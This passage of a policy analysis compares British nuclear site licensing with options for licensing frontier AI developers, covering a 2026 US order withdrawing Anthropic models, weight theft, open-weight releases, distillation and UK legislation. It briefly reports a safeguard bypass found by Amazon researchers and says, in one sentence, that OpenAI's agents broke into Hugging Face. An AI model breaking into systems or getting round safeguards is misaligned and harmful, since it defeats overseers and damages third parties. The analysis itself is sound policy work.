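Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while some of the engineers best placed to repair it could not. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence, although the safeguards Amazon had found a way round were Fable's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Under LC 31, ONR can stop a single operation and leave the rest of the site running. An AI regulator with the same power might have suspended the use of Fable for software security and left its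 other uses alone.

### A licensing regime without rules

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, concluded that frontier developers now need "an explicit green light from the government". The executive order of 2 June expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, but Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that he thought from the start it created a licensing regime in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of such a regime, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the model was already in use.

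OpenAI's behaviour supports this reading. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models first to a small group of partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request, because its main rival had just lost two products for a fortnight.

Ball wants Congress to pass a law that restrains the government as well as the companies. He compares the June order with a refusal by the Food and Drug Administration, which must rely on reasons that Congress has listed, explain them in writing and hear appeals. He would have politicians decide how much catastrophic risk the country should accept, and technical bodies judge questions such as how severe a jailbreak is. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, and Anthropic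 takes much the same view.

Other critics distrust the power itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also objected to growing central control over advanced computing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that a mandatory off switch is itself dangerous.

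Anthropic's history with the administration makes Thierer's worry hard to dismiss. Earlier in the year the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order. A statute would have given a shutdown power to the same people, who might have used it for the same motives and only written better reasons for doing so.

Congress had not passed a statute creating a formal power to stop models, but the administration stopped the models in June 2026 anyway. Opponents of a formal power therefore also have to explain how they would prevent the government from using informal ones.

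### The two powers compared

| | Direction under LC 31 | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A condition attached to a licence under a law on nuclear installations | Export-control law, which officials had never before used to restrict access to an AI model |
| Who decides | Inspectors with powers delegated through the Chief Nuclear Inspector | The Commerce Secretary, a political appointee |
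| Reasons given | LC 31 requires none, though ONR's policy calls for transparency | No specific reason in the letter; officials described the bypass verbally |
| Evidence required | No fixed threshold; ONR's policy calls for investigation first, and it can test the safety case | No published standard |
| Route to restart | ONR's consent | A licence or withdrawal of the order, with no published criteria; in practice, negotiation and a new classifier |
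| Appeal | Inside ONR on procedure, then judicial review | A lawsuit; a customer filed one after 11 days |

The wording of LC 31 is hardly stricter about reasons or evidence than Lutnick's letter. The British power is safer mainly because of who holds it and what they already know about the plant. A country that copied the condition into an AI law without also adopting the inspectors and safety cases would get something close to the June order, though with a firmer legal basis.

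ONR's timetable for appeals wouldn't suit AI either. It gives a company 21 working days to appeal, and the June order ended sooner than that. An AI developer would need a hearing within days and a deadline for the regulator to decide whether the model can restart.

The episode is poor evidence of how well formal licensing would work, because it involved no licence, inspector, safety case or agreed test. Nobody knows whether it prevented an attack. The government and the company were also already in dispute, so another developer might have settled the matter informally. The episode does show that a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, and that a government without a suitable law may use an unsuitable one.

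### Bills that would create a proper power

Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran on 23 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. ONR, by contrast, can use LC 31 before a catastrophe occurs.

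Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. They were close to proposing it in July, but disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that the company wanted public disclosure of risks to be mandatory and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions. That objection is compatible with Anthropic's support for blocking unsafe deployments if Anthropic meant a single decision before release. But Amazon's researchers reported their bypass after Fable's release, so a power that ended at release could not have been used to respond to it.

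By September, the draft Senate bill included a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

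Those terms would provide a law written for the purpose and a clear route to court, both of which were missing in June. They don't specify what evidence officials would need or how a company could get a blocked model released. Semafor reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill the following week, but by 14 September they had published no text. Any version that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse along with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

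## Models that can be copied and have no fixed site

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because people used it through servers that Anthropic controlled, but it could not have withdrawn a model that people had already downloaded. This problem rarely arises in nuclear law because a reactor stays in one place. A site licence names one company and one site, and ONR expects a map that marks the site's boundary unambiguously. The company needs a new licence to extend that boundary.

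An AI developer may run one model in many data centres and add another centre the following week. Copying the model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on a large hard drive, and a gigabit internet connection could transfer them in just over six hours.

### Licence conditions that depend on a boundary

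LC 2 requires the licensee to mark its boundary with fences or other suitable means and to keep unauthorised people out. A data centre can do the same, but a thief can still reach the weights remotely through the network. The list of people and programs allowed to read the weights is therefore the boundary that matters. After the events of July 2026, that list has to account for the developer's own agents, which already run inside its systems.

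Under LC 4, nobody may bring nuclear matter onto the site or store it there except under the licensee's arrangements. This rule translates fairly well to AI, since a developer decides what it loads onto its machines. A regulator could require a security check before a developer first put a model's weights in a new data centre, as well as checks on incoming training data. Betley and colleagues' experiment with flawed code suggests why the data checks might be worthwhile.

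Under LC 5, the licensee needs ONR's consent to send most nuclear matter anywhere in the United Kingdom other than a "relevant site", which usually means another licensed site. According to ONR's handbook, the licensee must record the amount, type, form and packaging of the matter it sends, the recipient's name and address, and the date. It must keep the record for 30 years, or for 50 years after any theft or loss.

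A rule like LC 5 would have been useful in two well-known cases where model weights leaked from recipients, because a regulator could have asked how each recipient would guard the file. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and somebody posted it publicly about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared.

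But the records would be less useful for weights than for plutonium. A stocktake will show that a canister is missing, but it won't show that a thief has copied a file, because the developer still has the original.

LC 34 requires the licensee, so far as is reasonably practicable, to contain radioactive material and ensure that none can escape undetected. Instruments can detect radiation outside a building, but a copied file leaves traces only in logs of network traffic and file access, which someone has to check. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to the indictment, he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year.

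Anthropic's cap on outgoing data is probably the closest equivalent to LC 34. At one megabyte a second, K3.1 Pro's weights would take about a month to copy.

A nuclear licensee's responsibility is also tied to its site and normally lasts until no danger from radiation remains there. Ending the responsibility and ending the licence are separate decisions. If the licence ends first, ONR can still give the company directions, and ministers must keep the site on a public list until at least 30 years after the responsibility ends.

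This rule could work for a model whose weights never left the developer's control. The developer would delete every copy, though an inspector could never be as sure that no hidden copy remained as one can be that a patch of ground is clean after a radiation survey. (Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so its responsibility would last as long.) The rule would not work for published weights, because the developer could delete its own copies, truthfully report that nothing dangerous remained on its premises and be free of responsibility while thousands of other people went on running the model.

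### Theft and the state of weight security

Outsiders know fairly little about how well developers guard their weights. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal them. Belfield noted that year that no company had reached RAND's third security level. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, for instance by requiring two people to authorise access to weights. It said the measures were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated ones. Its November 2026 training delay was partly meant to improve security further.

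One of the leading developers doesn't claim that it could keep out the best state hackers. It might still comply with a rule worded like LC 34, which requires only what is reasonably practicable. ONR can accept some leakage at a nuclear site because a small leak usually does limited harm. But one stolen copy of a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, so an AI regulator would need to decide whether a company should build a model that it can't reliably protect.

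A stolen model may spread less widely than a published one, because a government that steals one has good reason to keep it to itself. The number of organisations that hold the weights may rise only from one to two.

### The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for running the model on its chips, so users don't need American chips.

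Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking as training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its later trial-and-error training. It removed both from the public version's training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the effect with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version on 81%. Its predecessor, K3, succeeded on only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

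The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model Moonshot released to the public was still more than twice as successful at this test as its previous one. This may be partly because the company started late. The launch post on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so Moonshot began with a model that had already learned a great deal. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of small models' training data from the beginning, and found the knowledge hard to restore even with 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of further training. Nobody knows whether that would work as well for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

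Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released at least three months earlier. It also argues that open weights help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Both arguments are reasonable, but once a copy is on somebody else's computer, Moonshot can't block the user or repair a filter, as a closed model's developer can.

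### Imitation without copying

A rival can distill a stronger model using only its answers, so no weights need to leave the developer's servers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

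According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies tried to extract the models' written reasoning as well as their final answers. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

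The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and greatly reduced their costs and development times. They consider DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

Some of the advisory's details need caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out until later in 2025. But there is independent evidence of the general practice. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. It is less clear how much of China's progress this explains, since a company still has to train its own large model before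 that model can learn from another's output.

None of the nuclear conditions covers distillation well, because customers have paid for each answer they receive and the harm comes from collecting millions of them. The agencies recommend watching for unusual accounts, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Altered answers could harm a customer wrongly suspected of copying, especially one asking about medicine or engineering. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that AI companies must trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products, and the same trade-off applies here. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's earlier plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

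Outsiders can distil a model only if they can use it. A regulator that held back a leading model's release would therefore also delay imitators, but only to the extent that they depend on distillation.

### What could replace the site

The data centre is the most obvious substitute for a nuclear site. It has an address, a fence and a large electricity supply, and inspectors can visit it. ControlAI's proposed compute licence would regulate data centres directly. But the owner is often a cloud company that knows little about its customers' models, and closing one data centre doesn't stop a model that also runs in others. Licensing data centres also wouldn't cover anyone who runs a downloaded model on a cluster too small to need a licence.

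A second option is to attach duties to the weights, wherever they are. Nuclear law does something similar, since ONR regulates radioactive material on roads and railways under separate transport rules. A developer could keep a register of every authorised copy, with its location, custodian and an identifying hash, and keep the number of copies as low as it reasonably could. This would work well for the few organisations that a developer trusts with its weights. It would not cover imitations, which have different weights, and it would miss altered copies, which would have different hashes. If the weights were published, the duty would fall on everybody who had downloaded the file, and no regulator could inspect them all.

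The third option is to license the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for AI and Reddy supports. The British nuclear licence already names a company, so a legislator could keep that requirement and stop tying the licence to a mapped site. Nuclear regulation offers some precedent for duties that extend beyond the site boundary. If a power station's safety case relies on a sea wall outside the boundary, ONR expects the licensee to have a safety case and operating rules for anything done to the wall that may affect safety on the site. When a company orders major components before it has a licence, ONR also usually asks it to secure ONR access to the suppliers, wherever they are. A licensed AI developer could have the same duties for model weights in a rented data centre.

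But a company can go bankrupt, and its creditors could then sell its weights, which would be among its most valuable assets. LC 3 forbids a nuclear licensee to transfer its land without ONR's consent, and an AI licence would need a similar rule for selling weights or using them as collateral for a loan. A duty on the company also would not bind people who steal or download the weights, or unlicensed developers who imitate the model.

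It would probably be best to license the company instead of the site, require a register of the model's copies, and give inspectors the right to enter any data centre that holds one. Most of the British nuclear licence conditions would then apply to a closed model. They wouldn't cover a model that the company had published, or one that somebody else had built to match it.

### How far open-weight models trail

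In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. The table shows how far behind several models were on the day their weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
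| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The lag grows until the next open release. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leader, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, a model 93 days behind can complete tasks about 60% as long as the leader can.

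Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may mean some open models do better on familiar tests than on real work. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

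Suppose a government licensed only the leading developers, and one of them found that its new model had a dangerous ability and held it back. If open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, anyone could download a model with similar ability three to ten months later. The licence would have bought that much time. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, for example, and by early November anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which had a higher overall score than June's Fable 5. (An overall score isn't a measure of hacking, and Moonshot had trimmed that skill.)

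A delay of a few months can be valuable if people use it to repair software, but many repairs take longer to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. A three-month delay would help much less against a danger such as engineered pathogens, where defences may take years to build.

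Licensing the leaders still has some value despite the short lag, because a licence would also cover accidents during training and internal use, which tend to happen first at the companies with the most capable models. The lag may also depend on what the leaders release. But a licence for the leaders alone can't keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long.

### Watching the chips and licensing the release

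Supporters of licensing can reply that before anyone can copy a powerful open-weight model, somebody has to train it, which still takes scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Few sites can supply both, so a government could watch those sites and license the companies that use them. Chips also limit what a person can do with a downloaded model. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, so running one copy takes a small cluster, and running a thousand at once takes a large one.

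This reply is strong for the newest models but weakens over time for any fixed level of ability. Suppose the training run that first produces some dangerous ability draws 100 megawatts for three months, enough power for about 300,000 British homes. If the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year, the slowest rate in *The Closing Window*, a run of the same length would need 11 megawatts after two years and 1.2 after four, about as much as two dozen fast car chargers draw. At the paper's fastest rate, the run would need less than two megawatts after one year.

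Watching chips is also harder than the reply implies. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American rules had banned it from having. If the accusation is right, Moonshot got close to the frontier partly with hardware it was already barred from having. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, the next developer can skip most of the training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and now anyone with enough chips can do the same to K3.1 Pro.

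The other reply is that publishing weights can itself require a licence. LC 5 is a good precedent because it requires consent before a licensee sends dangerous material to somebody outside the licensing system.

The regulator would need something to compare each model with. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models, but a regulator might instead compare it with models people could already download. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open-weight, scored 85.7% on the hacking test, more than K3.1 Pro. By that standard, publishing K3.1 Pro gave attackers little that they lacked. But every approved model then becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without the regulator ever having a reason to refuse. A fixed limit on dangerous ability avoids this, but it may block a release when attackers already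 have something better, which deprives honest users of a good model and protects hardly anybody.

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, four weeks after the Chinese company Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. If an American regulator had refused Amazon permission, attackers could have used K3.1 Pro instead, unless the regulator somehow had power over Moonshot too.

Falling training costs weaken this second reply more slowly than the first. A large company that wants credit for its model will still apply for permission, even if training is cheap. The problem arises when a small group can afford to train a model and publish it anonymously. If training costs $100 million, perhaps a few dozen organisations could pay for it, and a regulator can know them all. At $1 million, there might be many thousands.

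A regulator that licensed only the leading developers could still use the time before others catch up. When a developer reported a dangerous new ability, the regulator could require it to assume in its safety case that a model anyone can download will have the same ability within six months, and to identify who needs to prepare and what they can finish by then. ONR similarly expects nuclear licensees to plan for floods they can't prevent.

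## Licensing developers based in another country

Britain had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro, and it has none over how American companies train their models. Nuclear regulators have less of this problem. ONR can license Hinkley Point C, although the French company EDF owns most of it, because the reactors and the company that holds the licence are in Britain. ONR has no say over EDF's six reactors at Gravelines, on the French coast about 60 kilometres from Dover, even though an accident there could harm people in Kent. Most frontier models, like the Gravelines reactors, are outside British regulators' control and could harm people in Britain, but millions of British people also use the models directly.

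### What Britain could license

Britain could license developers through their local offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. This would give a regulator people to question and, if necessary, prosecute. But ONR expects a licensee to be the "controlling mind" on its site, and the London branch of a Californian company doesn't decide when a training run starts. Google DeepMind comes closer, since its leaders work in London, but its parent company is American. Developers could also move their staff out of Britain.

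Selling to British customers is a firmer basis for requiring a licence, and the European Union's AI Act also bases its rules on sales in its own market. A regulator can require developers to provide evidence about their work abroad before they sell in Britain. The FDA, for example, inspects foreign factories that make medicines and can block imports from any that refuse inspection. But a condition of sale doesn't cover models that developers use only internally, and it can do little about open-weight models from abroad.

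The third option is to license computing centres on British soil, as ControlAI proposes. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a clause the Labour MP proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Such powers would be useful against an agent loose in a British data centre, but would have little effect on a developer that could serve British customers from Ireland instead. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July that the United States has 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features".

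British copyright law already shows that a rule achieves little if it depends on where training happens. Narayan has argued that copyright makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he needn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks this overstates the law, because a developer can buy the rights it needs and otherwise mainly risks being sued. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for training on its photographs, but had to drop that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

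### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations on the cybersecurity of essential services, such as energy and health, and digital services, such as cloud computing. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, it covers companies that provide those services in Britain wherever they are established. It also adds data centres. It was less clear whether the bill covered AI models. In August 2026 two peers proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services to find out whether the existing wording already included language models and agents, according to the explanatory note published by UK Parliament.

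The government proposed its own clause on 19 October. A week earlier, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) had told the Commons that Britain couldn't rely solely on AI companies to manage the risks of their technology. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting the industry.

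Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. Smith also complains that the clause arrived so late that Parliament had only about a day to examine it.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a broad power can have a modest purpose and later regulations will determine how far ministers use it. Smith thinks a developer could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company used its model, even an open-weight one. That is plausible if the energy company pays to use the model, but more doubtful if it downloaded the model, because the bill as first introduced let regulators designate only companies that supplied an essential service directly.

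Even on Smith's reading, the clause would give Britain some of ONR's powers to inspect and demand evidence, but no power to withhold consent before a developer trains or releases a model. Because it comes from a cybersecurity bill, it would also be awkward to use against a model whose main danger was helping someone make a pathogen.

Another part of the bill could affect foreign developers more. Amendments published in August would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable products they have already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that these powers are adapted from the ones Britain used to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. The order goes to the British customer, so it works even if the supplier ignores British law. But ministers wouldn't have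 to tell the supplier about the order, so a developer might not get the chance to correct a mistake in it.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament.

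### Reynolds, Burnham and the case for a law now

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a wider law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said no single country could pass such a law. He thinks having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials also fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models.

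Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to pursue an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. But Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish. Those protections would achieve little if Reynolds is right that no country can act alone.

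Supporters of a law can point to Labour's 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough (2026) says in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government hasn't introduced that legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make AI safety regulations, intended mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but it hadn't used them by October.

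Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave Byrne's position some support by calling for independent researchers to examine models before commercial release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wants open-weight models to be examined too.

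Timing is probably their best argument. Britain chairs the G20 for only a year, and a compact could take much longer to negotiate. Until one is agreed, the government would depend on companies' goodwill.

### When companies have held products back

Reynolds's fear has some basis. Companies have often released products late in places with stricter rules, or not at all.

| Product | Where it was missing | Dates | Length | Apparent reason |
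|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | EU | 21 March to 13 July 2023 | 114 days | Irish data protection regulator's questions |
| ChatGPT | Italy | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 28 days | Order from the data protection regulator |
| Claude 3 Opus, web version | EU | March to May 2024 | 71 days | Unconfirmed; software developers had access at once |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | EU | From September 2024 | No release date given | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
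| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | EU and Britain | 9 December 2024 to 28 February 2025 | 81 days | Probably compliance with local rules |
| Claude Fable 5 | Everywhere | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days | American export-control order |

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on how common this is. It examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. Co-author John Lidiard told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take this risk into account.

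But Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, and in the first five months of 2026 neither Britain nor the EU missed a public release. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. If so, an AI licence that required "adequate arrangements" without guidance on what was adequate could deter developers more than a stricter but clearer one.

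The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Data protection law also doesn't usually make a company wait for permission, whereas a British licence with a hold point before release would delay models by design. If the regulator took ONR's usual three months, British users would wait longer than Europeans waited for Claude 3 Opus, even if no developer threatened to leave.

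Companies do not always carry out threats to leave a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to go. Google threatened in 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a bill on paying news publishers, but stayed after Parliament passed an amended version. Meta did remove news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 over a similar law. News earned Meta little, so it could drop news and keep the rest of its Canadian business.

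### What leaving Britain would cost a developer

Britain produces a little over 3% of the world's economic output. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and gets 3% of it, or $1.5 billion, from Britain. If a British licence cost $10 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork, the developer would spend less than 1% of its British revenue on it. If the developer left Britain, it would lose the whole $1.5 billion, probably to a rival that had applied for the licence.

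The calculation changes if Britain tries to control training abroad. A 30-day hold that left a large training cluster idle could cost the developer $300 million. If the developer makes a 20% profit on its British sales, that loss would equal a full year's profit from Britain. A second hold in the same year would make the British market not worth staying in.

Reynolds's argument is therefore strong against a British hold on foreign training runs, but fairly weak against a duty to report incidents or submit safety evidence before selling a model in Britain. Many developers already prepare similar documents for the EU. If the leading developers also accept Australia's planned duties, it will be hard to argue that Britain is too small to ask for the same, since Australia's economy is less than half the size of Britain's.

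The American government could also cut Britain off, whatever the companies wanted. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Britain is vulnerable to this because it depends on American chips as well as models. Narayan proposes that Britain buy enough chips now, find more suppliers, and develop some technology that other countries need. He expects this to give Britain much more leverage within five years, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

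A country that avoids legislation can still lose access to frontier AI. Britain had no frontier AI law in June 2026, but it lost access to Fable when the United States restricted exports. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to access for Europeans than their own regulations.

The fear about the AI Security Institute is harder to answer. A British law could require tests of any model on sale in Britain, but it couldn't easily force a Californian company to share an unreleased model. Companies that now voluntarily share such models with the institute might stop, though they would then lose its expert testing.

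### What the nuclear convention does

Countries faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which spread radioactive material from Soviet Ukraine across Europe. In 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil nuclear power plants on land and has more than 90 members. Each member must have a licensing system, ban anyone from operating a plant without a licence, and keep its regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. The licence holder has the main responsibility for safety.

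Members of the convention write reports on their own nuclear safety, normally every three years, send each other written questions, and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention creates no international licence and no inspectors who can close a plant. A country planning a new plant must consult neighbours that the plant might affect and give them enough information to assess the danger themselves, but they cannot veto it. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards and, at a country's invitation, sends teams of foreign experts to review that country's regulator. ONR had a full review of this kind in 2019.

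The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies heavily on persuasion. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have set stricter aims for the design of new plants and for improvements to old ones. Members couldn't agree on it, and in 2015 they adopted a nonbinding declaration with similar aims instead.

A Manchester Compact on this model would let Britain question the United States, with other governments watching, about how it supervises OpenAI, but it wouldn't let Britain stop OpenAI from doing anything. It would also require members to have their own laws, so Britain would still need to pass a bill. Britain had already been licensing reactors for about 30 years when the nuclear convention was created.

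### Accepting another country's licence

The convention doesn't require one country to accept another's nuclear licence, and there is little reason for it to, since a power station stays in one place. Regulators do share some work. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed that each could use the other's assessments of a reactor design while still making its own decision. They aim to finish design reviews within two years.

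Aviation is a better precedent for AI because aircraft, like models, cross borders. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness as long as the issuing country meets agreed minimum standards. Countries can still act on their own in an emergency. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, Britain closed its airspace to all 737 MAXs a day before American regulators grounded them.

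AI licensing could divide the work in the same way. The regulator in the developer's home country would license the company, since it can visit the offices and check the security. Britain would accept that licence if the home country's rules met a shared standard, and would keep the power to suspend a model's use in Britain. The developer would then make one main application instead of a dozen. The arrangement would also give small countries more bargaining power. Together, Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of the world's output, and few developers could afford to lose all of those markets.

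The main obstacle is that the United States doesn't license AI developers, so Britain would have no American licence to recognise. China requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, but its rules focus largely on the chatbots' output. Britain could learn little from a Chinese registration about whether a model could hack a power station.

Britain could begin by accepting evidence submitted to foreign regulators, rather than their licences. It could use the safety report a developer sends to the EU's AI Office and ask only for what was missing. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) suggests that the two bodies could agree on consistent measures for evaluations, decide who tests what, and meet to interpret the results, while keeping some work separate where confidentiality or different priorities required it. The AI Office might need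 the developer's permission to share the report, but a developer that wanted quick access to the British market would have a reason to agree.

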